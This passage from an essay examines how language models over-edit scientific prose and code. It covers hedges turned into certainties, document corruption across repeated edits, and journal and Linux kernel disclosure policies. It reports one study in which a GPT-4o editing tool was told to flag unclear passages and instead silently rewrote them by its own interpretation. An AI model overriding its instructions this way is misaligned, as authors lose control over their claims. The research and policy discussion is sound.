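Here P is precision, the share of the system's edits that match corrections by human annotators, and R is recall, the share of the annotators' corrections that the system made. The formula gives more weight to precision, so a system that rewrites everything scores badly even if it fixes every error.

Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on English learners' essays. When they simply asked for a version with all grammatical and spelling errors fixed, precision was often below 45%, meaning that more than half of the edits were ones the annotators had not made.

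More careful instructions helped a lot. The researchers banned paraphrasing, listed the permitted types of correction, gave examples, and submitted 15 sentences at a time instead of one. On a separate set of essays, these changes together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's precision by 20.8 percentage points. A further refined prompt brought its precision to 82%, matching the best specially trained system. But the models also missed more errors. In the first tests, banning paraphrasing lowered recall by 6 to 22 points.

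These figures don't measure changes in meaning directly, because an edit that the annotators didn't make could be a harmless synonym or an equally good correction. But the author still has to check each one, and a harmful change is easier to miss among dozens of harmless ones. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) proposes having a model correct a text several times and keeping only the edits that recur. This would remove occasional edits, but not a change the model makes every time, such as dropping "may".

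*The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (Uluslu, Gales and colleagues, 2026) found that the wording of a request also matters, based on tests with GPT-4o mini and 450 learners' essays. The study measured each version's distance from a careful human correction as a percentage of words.

| Version | Distance from the human correction |
|---|---|
| The learner's original | 13.0% |
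| Correction by a specialised minimal-edit system | 9.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to correct the grammar | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to rewrite but keep the meaning and tone | 54.2% |

When a language model was asked simply to correct the grammar, the edited essays were twice as far from the human correction as the uncorrected originals. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning still scored these versions highly, at 0.924 for the grammar edits and 0.847 for the rewrites, where 1 is a perfect match. But one learner had written about looking for ways to learn English, and the rewrite mentioned only ways to "improve their skills". That is vaguer about which skills, yet the two sentences are similar enough to score well.

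### A model and a human copyeditor

Human editors over-edit too, as Harwood's experiment with proofreaders showed. *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?* (August, Gray and colleagues, 2026) compared how a professional copyeditor, the free version of Grammarly and a University of Michigan tool that runs on GPT-4o edited eight paragraphs from two draft papers by Ugandan health researchers. The copyeditor was more restrained than the GPT-4o tool.

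| Changes for readability | GPT-4o tool | Human editor | Grammarly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved the text | 51 | 19 | 2 |
| Made no real difference | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Made it worse | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 21 | 5 |

The GPT-4o tool made the most improvements, but the author would have had to separate them from 32 useless or harmful changes. It also removed ten pieces of key information from one of the papers, including citations and a reference to a table. Without a citation, readers may not be able to tell whether a claim comes from the authors or from someone else's study.

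The prompt instructed the tool to flag any passage whose meaning was unclear instead of revising it, the equivalent of an author query. The human editor flagged seven passages. The tool flagged none and rewrote unclear text according to its own interpretation.

August and colleagues describe their study as preliminary. It covers eight paragraphs and one human editor, who works for a training programme that some of the researchers help to run. The researchers also judged the edits themselves. They ran the tool in October 2024, so the counts are for a model that is now old.

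### Hedges in scientific and medical sentences

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on hedges. The researchers asked five models to paraphrase each of 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They also asked the models to rewrite the findings for *The New York Times* and the radiology sentences for patients.

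Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether each original or its new version expressed more certainty. It wasn't told which was the original, and it judged every pair twice, once in each order, because models can favour whichever text comes first.

The paraphrases changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences, depending on the model, and 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences. In one case, a radiologist listed a lung disease as one possible explanation for what the scan showed. The paraphrase presented it as the explanation, which could lead a doctor to treat the patient for it too soon.

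Most of the models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. But GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 strengthened and weakened the scientific findings about equally often, and Llama weakened more radiology sentences than it strengthened.

Hedged sentences have more room to become stronger than weaker, but this doesn't fully explain why models strengthen claims more often than they weaken them. Belem and colleagues checked by comparing equal numbers of the least and most certain sentences. Most models strengthened 50–75% of the least certain scientific sentences but weakened only 20–50% of the most certain ones.

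These percentages include slight differences in certainty, which people often disagree about. When 129 people judged a sample of 240 pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts correlated better with the group's average opinion (0.47) than a typical person's did (0.34). The study is therefore good evidence of a tendency, but it does not show that up to 64% of paraphrases would mislead a reader.

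The models also distorted claims when they edited longer texts. In 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that the researchers could match between versions, and strengthened claims 3 to 11 times as often as they weakened them. The researchers have not yet checked this method against human judgements as thoroughly. The abstracts are closer to what a scientist would paste into an assistant, though the tasks included summaries as well as paraphrases.

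### What happens after several edits

Authors usually make more than one request. They might ask an assistant to shorten a paragraph, then make it flow better, then match a journal's style. If each request includes only the latest version, the model can't restore a "may" that it removed two rounds earlier.

Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase text for five rounds, feeding each output into the next round. Most of the change to scientific findings happened in the first round, but the change to radiology sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five. The share that models had weakened stayed roughly flat, so the errors did not cancel out.

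The radiology sentences contained about three times as many words expressing uncertainty (4.84 per 100 words, compared with 1.54). This gave the models more hedges to remove over time, although the researchers don't claim it fully explains the difference.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, studied longer sequences of tasks on whole documents. They wrote pairs of tasks in which the second undoes the first. In one pair, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by expense type, then merges them back into one file, ordered by date. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference is an error.

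Nineteen models each went through ten such pairs, or 20 edits, on documents from 52 fields of work. The scores, out of 100, measure how much of the original was still correct.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

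The best three models lost an average of 25% of the content. About 80% of that loss came from single rounds that each removed 10 points or more. In many other rounds, the models reproduced the document almost perfectly, so a user who finds the first few edits clean could easily stop checking before a serious error occurs.

Weaker models erred mostly by leaving content out. The strongest models more often kept an item but got it wrong, which is harder to notice. For example, a reader is more likely to notice that a recipe is missing butter than that it lists 800 grams instead of 200.

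Laban and colleagues asked models to reorganise whole documents, which they found was harder than making local changes, and nobody reviewed the work between edits. They did not test polishing, so an author should not expect a 25% loss from 20 rounds of grammar correction. Longer documents also fared worse. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 had lost about 9% of the content of 1,000-token documents (roughly 750 words), but 40% of the content of documents ten times as long. An author might therefore do better to give the model a paper one section at a time.

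### Do newer models do better?

Newer models are better at keeping a document intact. Laban and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 that came out 16 months apart, and the score after 20 edits rose from 14.7 to 71.5. At that pace, the losses in the table may already be out of date.

Progress in preserving hedges is less clear. Belem and colleagues also tested larger models from three companies on the news and radiology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the scientific findings it rewrote as news, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But on the radiology paraphrases, their rates were similar, at 27% and 29% respectively. GPT-5.4 mini did best on the paraphrases, with 11%, while the full GPT-5.4 changed 19%. GPT-5.4 mini was also the judge, but a different method of measuring certainty ranked the GPT models in the same order.

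Unlike most of the other models, GPT-5.4 weakened findings more often than it strengthened them when it rewrote them as news (about 31% versus 15%). Weakening a finding also misinforms readers, for example by telling them that a drug "might" help when a large trial found that it does.

The newest models in these studies date from the first half of 2026, and the stronger ones released since may well preserve certainty better. In this study, though, bigger models were not reliably better, and direct instructions solved only part of the problem. When the researchers told the five original models to preserve the meaning and certainty and add nothing unsupported, the share of scientific sentences whose certainty changed fell from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news versions.

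### Changes that alter a claim

The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it changed the meaning. An author comparing two versions will learn more by looking for particular kinds of change. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of change | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | The drug may reduce relapse. | The drug reduces relapse. |
| Cause for correlation | Patients who took the drug relapsed less often. | The drug prevented relapses. |
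| Scope | The drug reduced relapse in women over 60. | The drug reduces relapse in women. |
| Quantity | A third of patients relapsed. | Many patients relapsed. |
| Negation | Relapse was not uncommon. | Relapse was uncommon. |
| Attribution | The manufacturer reports that the drug is safe. | The drug is safe. |
| Stance | I doubt that hospitals should adopt the drug yet. | Hospitals should weigh the drug's benefits and risks. |

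Edits can also make the opposite changes. They can add a hedge, narrow a claim the author meant to be general, or credit a finding to "studies" the author never mentioned, as GPT-5 mini did with the student's statistic.

The evidence on how often these changes happen is uneven. Belem and colleagues measured certainty, which covers hedges and overlaps with attribution. For negation and causes, the clearest evidence here comes from single examples, such as Claude's reversed comparison and the causes that GPT-5 mini supplied for the car accident. These examples show that such errors happen, but a model might make them in one edit in ten or one in a thousand.

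An author comparing the two versions side by side can easily spot a missing "not" or a different number, but a change in scope can be harder to notice. In the table, the edit drops "over 60" and also changes "reduced" to "reduces", which turns a report of what happened in one trial into a claim about what the drug does in general. An author approving a list of changes could easily mistake the new verb for a tense correction.

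A change in stance is often the hardest to check because it can happen without any single sentence being wrong. GPT-5 mini's general revision of the essay about the car accident kept the student's wariness and refusal to buy a self-driving car, but put them after a statement of support for the technology. As a result, the student's conclusion became a reservation.

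## Can any test separate polishing from contribution in prose?

Scientists increasingly agree that authors should disclose their use of AI, but Resnik and colleagues note that people still disagree about which contributions this covers. Journals and researchers have suggested deciding by what the author asked for, how many words changed, whether the claims stayed the same, who had the ideas, or what credit a human would deserve for the same help. These tests can give different answers even for one short paragraph.

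### One paragraph, three edits

Suppose a researcher has written these 80 words about an imaginary study:

> We studied 412 retired teachers in Leeds for three years. Each spring, a nurse tested there memory and ask how often they walked. Among healthy teachers, daily walking accompanied slower memory loss. Age, income and schooling did not explained the difference. Walking groups may therefore help pensioners to live independently for longer. They also costs little, because volunteers can lead them. We did not test whether walking speed matters. A larger study in several cities should now examine that question.

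She first asks a language model to correct the errors, and it changes "there" to "their", "ask" to "asked", "explained" to "explain" and "costs" to "cost".

She then asks it to make the corrected paragraph read better. It might return a complete rewrite:

> We followed 412 retired teachers in Leeds for three years. Each spring, a nurse tested their memory and asked how often they walked. Among those in good health, memory declined more slowly in people who walked daily. Age, income and education did not explain the difference. Group walks might therefore help retired people stay independent for longer. They are also cheap, because volunteers can lead them. We did not test whether walking pace matters. Researchers should study that next, with more people in several cities.

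Or it might leave six of the eight sentences alone and make a three-word edit to the other two:

> Among teachers, daily walking caused slower memory loss.

> Walking groups will therefore help pensioners to live independently for longer.

Here the model has removed a limit by deleting "healthy", turned a correlation into a causal claim by replacing "accompanied" with "caused", and removed a hedge by replacing "may" with "will".

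### How many words changed?

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-word changes that turns one text into another. As a share of the original length, it is

D = (S + I + X) / N

where S is the number of words replaced, I the number inserted, X the number deleted, and N the number of words in the original.

The correction replaces four of 80 words, so D is 5%. The three-word edit replaces two words and deletes one, so D is about 4%. The rewrite takes at least 78 edits (73 replacements and five insertions), so D is 78/80, or about 98%.

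By this measure, the edit that changed the study's findings was the smallest of the three. A threshold that exempted the researcher's spelling corrections from disclosure would also exempt the edit in which the model changed her claim of correlation to one of causation.

Edit distance also counts a moved sentence as a deletion and an insertion. If a model swapped two long paragraphs, the distance could be large even though the author wrote every sentence.

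The number is still useful to someone who cares about expression. An examiner marking the researcher's English, for example, would want to know that a model had replaced nearly all of it. Elsevier's test of sentence structure and the Authors Guild's limit on minor uses of AI measure much the same thing less precisely.

### Did every claim survive?

A test closer to the definition of polishing is to list the claims in the text before and after the edit and check which ones were kept, removed or added. The EU's exemption for edits that do not substantially alter the "semantics" of a text relies on this kind of comparison.

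Entailment makes this comparison precise. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. If an edit keeps every claim and adds none, each version entails the other.

Checking only whether the original claims survive an edit can miss claims that the edit adds. The three-word edit would pass that check because it entails the original. If walking groups *will* help pensioners, then they *may* help. If walking *caused* slower memory loss among all the teachers, then it normally accompanied slower loss among the healthy ones. But the original does not entail the edit, because it leaves open whether walking was the cause, whether teachers in poor health also benefited, and whether the groups will help at all.

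The table counts one main claim per sentence in the original, and counts separately each way in which an edit goes beyond it.

| Measure | Correction | Rewrite | Three-word edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 5% | 98% | 4% |
| Original claims kept | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Claims added | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| The edit entails the original | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The original entails the edit | Yes | Yes | No |

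Although the three-word edit loses nothing in strict logic, readers can no longer tell that the author isn't sure, which she had indicated by writing "may".

The rewrite's clean result also depends on a generous reading. It changes "pensioners" to "retirees", although some people retire before they draw a pension. This might be a serious mistake in a paper on pension law, but it hardly matters in a study of memory. Whoever applies the test needs to know the subject to decide which differences in meaning are small enough to ignore. If no difference could be ignored, almost any rewording would count as a contribution.

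One reader of the philosophy news site Daily Nous argues in a comment on its *Ethics Announces AI Policy* that different words mean different things, so it is hard to confine AI to presentation, and authors should acknowledge all rewording. This is a reasonable argument for disclosure, but it doesn't help an author tell a harmless rewording from a harmful one.

If the researcher asks the model to shorten a text from 80 words to 40, it will probably have to drop some claims, such as the low cost of walking groups. The comparison will show what the model dropped, but not whether the researcher would have chosen to drop it.

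Similarity scores, such as those based on embeddings, are a poor substitute for comparing claims. A single score averages over the whole text, so two altered sentences can go unnoticed among six unchanged ones. The usual scores are also symmetrical, so changing "may" to "will" gets the same score as changing "will" to "may", and the score doesn't show whether the claim became stronger or weaker. Testing for entailment can show this, because the stronger claim entails the weaker one but not the reverse.

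### What did the author ask for?

Comparing claims takes time. Going by the request is much easier, because the author knows what it was and can save it. Hosseini et al. (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, argue that a model will do exactly what it is asked, whether that is improving grammar, style and readability or writing new sentences. They had earlier supported mandatory disclosure, but now think it is unnecessary and counterproductive for writing assistance.

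Their argument holds only if the output matches the request, and often it doesn't. Matsubara points out that many journals require authors to disclose using AI to "create, review, revise, or edit" a text but not to check its grammar, yet in his comparison the two kinds of prompt gave nearly the same result. In the walking example, the same request produced both the rewrite and the three-word edit. The researcher behaved identically in both cases, so the request is a fair basis for judging her honesty, but readers can learn little from it about what happened to her findings.

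Resnik and Hosseini (2025), in *Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication*, would make disclosure mandatory only if the use of AI was both intentional and substantial. They count a use as intentional if the author employs the AI directly with a specific goal. This would probably excuse someone whose email program fixed a typing error without being asked.

The researcher used the model intentionally all three times, but she never intended to write "caused". So the result depends on whether "substantial" refers to the amount of text or to its effect. The publishers' word "significant" has the same ambiguity.

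### Lists of tasks

Other proposals replace the general definition with a list of AI uses. An early example was the ACL organisers' 2023 set of cases, which ranged from language help to new ideas. The STM Association published its classification in 2025. The Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy (GAIDeT), also from 2025, treats AI use as a set of tasks that researchers delegate.

Lists make disclosures easier to write and compare. An author can pick "language editing" from a menu instead of writing a paragraph, and readers know that other authors chose from the same options. Comparison becomes harder if every journal has its own menu. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) calls for a common one, on the principle that researchers should be as transparent about AI as about any other contribution to their work.

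But someone still has to decide which tasks count as polishing. The Goettingen Journal of International Law's *We've Updated Our Article Guidelines* (2025) lets authors use AI for "non-substantive tasks such as language editing, citation management and outlining". Outlining is an odd inclusion, because an outline sets which points an article makes and in what order, so a model that supplies one has contributed structure. The journal forbids authors to draft any substantive content with AI, but an author could follow a model's entire outline without breaking that rule.

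*My Adventure in AI-Assisted “Writing” and Detection* (2026), a legal scholar's post on the blog Opinio Juris, treats outlining differently. It reproduces ChatGPT's list of ten academic tasks and describes structural planning as partly "deciding how the argument should unfold". The blogger thinks that most scholars would call it misconduct to have a model write any part of an article, and that opinions differ about the other tasks.

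That list seems to rank tasks from least to most serious by how close the model gets to the final text. It starts with finding sources and ends with writing the whole paper. Proposing claims and counterarguments comes fifth and commenting on a finished draft comes seventh, an order that someone who cares about ideas would reverse. The eighth task, rewriting, covers substantial revisions of "prose, organization, or argument", which puts a change of wording in the same category as a change of position.

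Classifying edits by the tool used has a similar weakness. *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process* (2026) reports that the publisher Sage requires disclosure of generative tools such as ChatGPT but not of assistive ones such as Grammarly. All three edits to the walking paragraph came from the same model, so this rule would treat them alike.

### Who had the idea?

*Ethics*, a journal of moral and political philosophy, focuses more on where ideas came from. Under its policy, an author who uses AI to find objections to an argument and presents them as her own commits plagiarism. If she cannot identify a human source for an objection, she should add a note saying she first learned of it through ChatGPT.

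Suppose the walking researcher asks a model what a critic might say about her study. One objection in the output is that memory could affect walking, because people who are losing their memory may stop going out alone. She agrees and writes a sentence about it in her own words. The paper contains no AI-generated text, and a comparison of drafts would show only her own typing. She would still have to disclose the help under the *Ethics* rule.

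The objection matters more to her paper than the whole rewrite because it offers a different explanation of her main finding, but the rewrite would rank higher by word count.

The policy also says that presenting an AI tool's sentences as one's own words is plagiarism, which seems to cover the rewrite. But the editor-in-chief, Douglas Portmore, told readers of Daily Nous that he didn't think the policy covered help with wording. He compared using ChatGPT this way to using a thesaurus or copyeditor, and considered it honest even without an acknowledgement. In his view, authors take credit for the ideas they convey, and the words remain theirs.

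This distinction is harder to apply to another case in the same discussion. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher, described several diagrams to Claude and asked it to write the code to draw them. Portmore thought the policy would require him to disclose this. But Easwaran supplied the content and Claude supplied the form, just as when a model rewords an author's paragraph. It isn't obvious why only the diagrams need to be disclosed. Perhaps readers assume that an author drew a diagram unaided but don't assume the same about a polished sentence. If so, the rule depends on what readers expect as well as on who had the idea.

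Finding the origin of an idea is also difficult. A model may repeat an objection that a philosopher published years ago. The *Ethics* policy warns that crediting ChatGPT would then be like crediting a colleague for an objection John Rawls raised. Authors may need to find the original source. Daniel Weltman, another commenter, doubted that ChatGPT can reliably report where its ideas came from.

By this test, the three-word edit is a contribution, because the model introduced the claim that walking caused the difference. But the author would hardly want credit for that claim, and she would delete it if she knew where it came from.

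### What would a human helper deserve?

The European Journal of International Law (EJIL) published its first AI policy in July 2026, and judges a model's contribution by what a person would be owed for the same work. Akira Kato describes and criticises the policy in EJIL: Talk!'s *Generating the New World* (2026), on the journal's own blog. The policy starts from the principle that AI may complement human intelligence in scholarship but should not replace it. A submission has to meet two requirements:

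1. It contains a significant intellectual contribution.
2. The named authors' intellectual contribution "clearly outweighs the contribution of Gen AI".

A submission fails the second requirement if the AI's contribution would have made a human helper a co-author. Under the policy, readers should interpret these terms according to best practice on authorship and responsibility in legal scholarship. Authors must also disclose their AI use, and they risk severe sanctions.

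Kato considers this permission line stricter than the general trend among international law journals, most of which require authors to disclose any AI use beyond minimal ones such as language checking.

The co-authorship clause makes the test stricter than "clearly outweighs" suggests. If one scholar does four-fifths of the work on an article and another does the rest, the first scholar's contribution clearly outweighs the second's, but both may deserve to be authors. If an AI did the second scholar's share, the submission would fail the test.

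All three edits to the walking paragraph would pass. A person who reworded it throughout might deserve thanks, and one who corrected four errors perhaps a little less. Someone who inserted "caused" into another scholar's findings would deserve blame. The three-word edit therefore ranks last under this test, though it ranks first when claims are compared. The test still serves EJIL's purpose, because the journal wants to know whose scholarship it is publishing, and authors are separately responsible for accuracy.

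#### The reasons behind the policy

In their editorial comment on the policy, Sarah Nouwen and Michael Waibel explain its analogy with human authorship practice. An earlier debate shows how people around the journal came to think this way. Joseph Weiler described it in I·CONnect's *The human ChatGPT* (2024), after the advisory boards of EJIL and the constitutional law journal I•CON had discussed what to do about AI submissions.

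Some board members thought that a journal's job was to publish good scholarship, even if a model had written most of it. Others called such use of a model another form of plagiarism. Weiler added that accepting an AI-generated article may be unjust to the scholar whose article it displaces, because good journals receive more good work than they can print, and publishing in them leads to appointments and promotions. The boards had reached no conclusion when one member asked how using ChatGPT differed from using a research assistant.

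Weiler found two cases easy. An assistant who compiles a bibliography, or finds every case in which a court discussed animal rights, deserves a footnote. An assistant who wrote most of an article should be named as an author, even if the professor supplied all the ideas. For everything in between, he suggested asking whether a colleague who gave the same help would expect to be a co-author. He believed a line exists there but offered no rule for finding it.

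His second easy case shows how much the analogy depends on the field. In medicine, a writer who only puts a researcher's ideas into prose is not an author under the ICMJE's criteria. If AI turned a scholar's notes into an article, a law journal that followed Weiler's view would have to reject it, while a journal that used medicine's definition of authorship could accept it.

Weiler also quoted principles from the German association of constitutional lawyers. Under them, anyone who adds a substantial intellectual contribution is a co-author, but the drafter does not lose authorship because of "mere changes to wording and language". That supports treating the rewrite as polishing.

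He also noticed that a helper's role can change during the work. An assistant on a routine literature review may make such sharp observations that the professor should invite the assistant to be a co-author. This is a problem for lists of tasks, because the author would still report a literature review.

#### Kato's objections

Kato doubts that authorship practice is clear enough to serve as a standard. Even when a research assistant is human, scholars can't objectively settle whether the assistant deserves co-authorship or only thanks. Collecting literature already involves judging what is relevant, and this judgement is sometimes normative. Weiler suggested discussing co-authorship with an assistant at the outset, which Kato takes as a sign of how hard it is for an outsider to decide afterwards.

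The objection has some force, but journals already operate with unclear authorship norms, and few people would abolish authorship because of them. The analogy seems weaker for a different reason. A research assistant who feels cheated can complain, which gives the professor some reason to be fair. An author who uses a language model faces no such complaint. Only she sees what the model contributed, and she wants the article published.

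Kato also finds the analogy fragile because the policy calls the authors' contribution "intellectual" but not the AI's. The drafters may not have wanted to credit a model with intellect, but it is hard to say that one contribution outweighs the other without a common measure.

Kato also has a practical worry that a high or unclear hurdle, together with possible sanctions, could spread from a prominent journal to others and hold back a necessary change in how scholars work. Niccolò Ridi is more favourable, calling the policy "carefully worded and wisely narrow" in the opening of his post, which appears in EJIL: Talk!'s *Artificial Intelligence*.

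More than 30 journals in the neighbouring field of International Relations have adopted the same general idea by signing IA over AI (2026), a commitment to value human intellectual labour over artificial intelligence in what they accept. Each journal still has its own policy, so they may draw the line between polishing and contribution in different places.

### Small edits that add up

Tests that use a threshold have trouble with repeated edits. Suppose a journal exempts from disclosure any edit that changes less than 10% of the words. The walking researcher repeatedly asks the model for small improvements to her 80-word paragraph. Each round changes seven words, or about 9%, so each is exempt. If the model replaces different words each time, 77 of the original 80 will be gone after 11 rounds, and she still won't have to disclose anything.

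Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does.

For word counts, the solution is to compare the final text with the author's own draft and ignore the versions in between, which makes the total change obvious. But this works only if she kept the draft and if the text was once entirely hers. Many authors revise a model's suggestions, ask for more, and add new sentences of their own as they go, which fits the concept of "dynamic interplay" that Kato's critique draws on. By the tenth round, it may be impossible to say which version should serve as the original.

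Claims can drift in the same way. A model might change "walking groups might help" to "walking groups can help", and in a later round to "walking groups help". An author who compares each version only with the previous one could accept both changes as stylistic, although together they present a possibility as a fact.

Small suggestions can also add up to a large contribution. Over several months, a model might propose a better title, a missing counterexample, a different order for the sections and a narrower conclusion. A colleague who made one of these suggestions would get at most a line of thanks, but one who made them all might expect to be an author. EJIL's test handles this better than a word count because it covers the AI's contribution to the whole submission. However, the author has to remember the suggestions, and those she accepted most easily may be the hardest to recall.

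### Is a vague line still usable?

The existence of edits that are hard to classify doesn't show that polishing and contributing are the same thing. People use vague boundaries all the time. Nobody can name the minute when dusk begins, but drivers still know to switch on their headlights before it is completely dark.

A journal could treat AI editing in a similar way. It could agree with its authors that correcting "there" to "their" is polishing and that supplying a new objection is a contribution, give a few more examples of each, and ask authors to disclose anything in between. The researcher would declare the rewrite without having to decide whether it was polishing or contribution. Two honest authors could classify such an edit differently and still both disclose it.

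This works for a disclosure line because disclosing too much usually does little harm. It helps much less with a permission line such as EJIL's, because an author who declares a doubtful use may still have her article rejected.

Lingard and colleagues warn that "When in doubt, disclose" is not as simple as it sounds while the thresholds remain blurred. They want explicit rules that journals revise as practice changes, and they want journals to say more openly that they won't punish authors who disclose. They also point out that authors help create the standard by disclosing. If enough authors describe the same kind of rewrite, and editors respond consistently, later authors will have a precedent to follow. The middle ground between polishing and contribution should then shrink, although new uses of AI will keep adding to it.

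If the middle ground is too wide, authors will disclose nearly everything and readers will stop paying attention. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* proposes telling editors about every use but readers only about the riskier ones, which would help. The commentary also argues that a yes-or-no disclosure was acceptable when AI played a limited part in writing, but that authors now need clearer practical guidance.

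A rule for doubtful cases also depends on authors having doubts. The researcher in the walking example would probably hesitate over the rewrite, because she can see that almost every word is new. The three-word edit looks minor, so she might approve it at a glance and not disclose it, although it is the only one of the three that changed the finding she reports.

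## Where does the line fall in computer code?

Unlike the walking researcher, a programmer can check a small edit by running the code before and after it and comparing the results. If the test for code is whether an edit preserves behaviour rather than meaning, then reformatting, renaming variables and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) all count as polishing.

A programmer can prove that some edits are harmless. A C compiler, which turns source code written in C into machine instructions, ignores extra spaces. If the code compiles to the same instructions before and after an edit, it behaves the same in every case. Refactoring usually changes the instructions, though, so programmers rely on tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

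Suppose an online shop uses this Python function, which looks up the delivery fee for an order and charges £5 if the order doesn't list one:

```python
def delivery_fee(order):
    fee = order.get("fee")
    if fee is None:
        fee = 5
    return fee
```

The programmer asks an assistant to tidy it, and gets this:

```python
def delivery_fee(order):
    return order.get("fee") or 5
```

The new version is shorter and passes both the shop's tests. But in Python, `or` uses the second value if the first is missing *or zero*, so customers with free delivery now pay £5.

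| Fee listed in the order | Original charges | Tidied version charges | Did the shop test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £3 | £3 | £3 | Yes |
| None | £5 | £5 | Yes |
| £0 | £0 | £5 | No |

A third test would catch the error, but someone has to think of it first. Programmers also have to decide which effects count as behaviour. Most people would call it polishing to reword an error message, unless another program searches the log for the old wording.

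Even a test that covers the right case can miss some errors. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) relays reports that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, used the coding assistant Claude Code to relieve a bottleneck when many processors read the same file. The assistant wrote the implementation and the tests, and Torvalds ran the benchmarks. Reviewers then found a race condition, an error that occurs only when operations happen in a particular order, so a test can run many times without triggering it. And if one assistant writes both the code and its tests, it may overlook the same case in both.

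### Changing more than the fix requires

Models can over-edit code as well as prose. Suppose the original function had mistakenly contained `if not fee`, which also charges £5 for free delivery. The bug can be fixed by changing one line, but an assistant might also rename `fee` throughout, add comments and reject negative fees. The tests would still pass, but the programmer would have to read a whole new function to find the one line she asked for. If the shop records refunds as negative fees, the extra check would also break refunds.

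Over-editing is easier to measure in code than in prose. A researcher can take a working program, insert one known fault and ask a model to repair it. Undoing the fault is certainly enough, so the researcher can compare the size of the model's edit with the size of that repair:

excess = lines the model changed / lines in the known repair

If the known repair changes one line and the model changes nine, the excess is 9. The measure makes sense only for repairs that pass the tests, because otherwise a model that did nothing would score best. It also counts every extra line equally, whether the line contains a useful comment or a new fault.

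An instruction such as "fix only this fault" should reduce unnecessary changes, but it may also make models miss real errors, as the ban on paraphrasing did in Karpo and Chernodub's grammar tests. In code, failing tests would reveal some of these errors. Developers could also train a model to make smaller edits by rewarding repairs that pass the tests and penalizing extra changes, although too large a penalty would discourage repairs that need many lines.

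Reviewers can also ask for the tidying and the repair as separate changes, then check that the tidying doesn't affect the code's behaviour and that the repair changes it only as intended.

### The kernel's list of trivial changes

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, send patches, or proposed changes, to maintainers, who are each responsible for part of the code. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* gives examples of what contributors may leave unmentioned and what they should disclose. Dave Hansen added these guidelines to the kernel's documentation in January 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/generated-content.rst* (2026).

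| May go unmentioned | Should be disclosed |
|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar corrections | A description of the change that AI wrote, or that a contributor translated from another language |
| Completing names and standard phrases | A new function from a chatbot |
| Renaming variables | Changes from Coccinelle, a tool that applies one rule across many files |
| Reformatting | A file that an assistant drafted and a person cleaned up |

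The guidelines apply when a tool created "a meaningful amount of content" in a patch. "Meaningful" is as vague as the publishers' "significant", so it's unclear whether the delivery function's tidy-up counts. The tidy-up adds only one line, but it isn't purely mechanical like renaming a variable. Under the guidelines, contributors who are in doubt should disclose the tool's use.

It is surprising that the guidelines include Coccinelle, because its changes can be entirely mechanical. But the guidelines are mainly meant to save reviewers' time, which they describe as scarce. A reviewer who knows that one script made 200 similar edits can check the script first, instead of working out the pattern from the edits. For the same reason, contributors who generated most of their code from a few prompts should include the prompts.

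Under the kernel's guidelines, contributors should also say if a tool found the problem that a patch fixes, even if a person wrote every line of the fix. This is partly to give credit and partly to let other developers know about a tool they may want to try. *Ethics* has a similar rule for objections that an author got from ChatGPT.

Disclosure has a price, because maintainers may respond by asking for extra tests, reviewing the patch later than others or rejecting it outright.

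### What other projects are worried about

Fedora, a version of Linux, adopted a policy in October 2025 that made contributors accountable for everything they submitted. They had to disclose AI use if a significant part of a contribution came unchanged from a tool, but not if they used AI for routine help with grammar, spelling and clarity. If AI drafted a file and a person then cleaned it up, the kernel's rules would require disclosure, but Fedora's would not clearly require it.

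LLVM, a project that makes tools for building compilers, adopted a policy in early 2026 that focused more on protecting reviewers' time. Contributors had to read and check generated code themselves before asking anyone to review it, and they had to label substantial amounts of it. The policy also barred the use of AI on the easy tasks that the project sets aside for beginners. A reviewer who helps a newcomer with such a task is training a future colleague, and that effort is wasted if the newcomer only passes the comments to a model.

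Gentoo, another version of Linux, and NetBSD, a separate operating system, restrict AI-generated code itself. Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code* describes both as having banned AI-generated submissions. Gentoo's council cited concerns about copyright, quality and ethics in 2024. NetBSD presumes generated code is legally tainted because the model may have reproduced someone else's code. It requires written approval from its core team before anyone adds such code.

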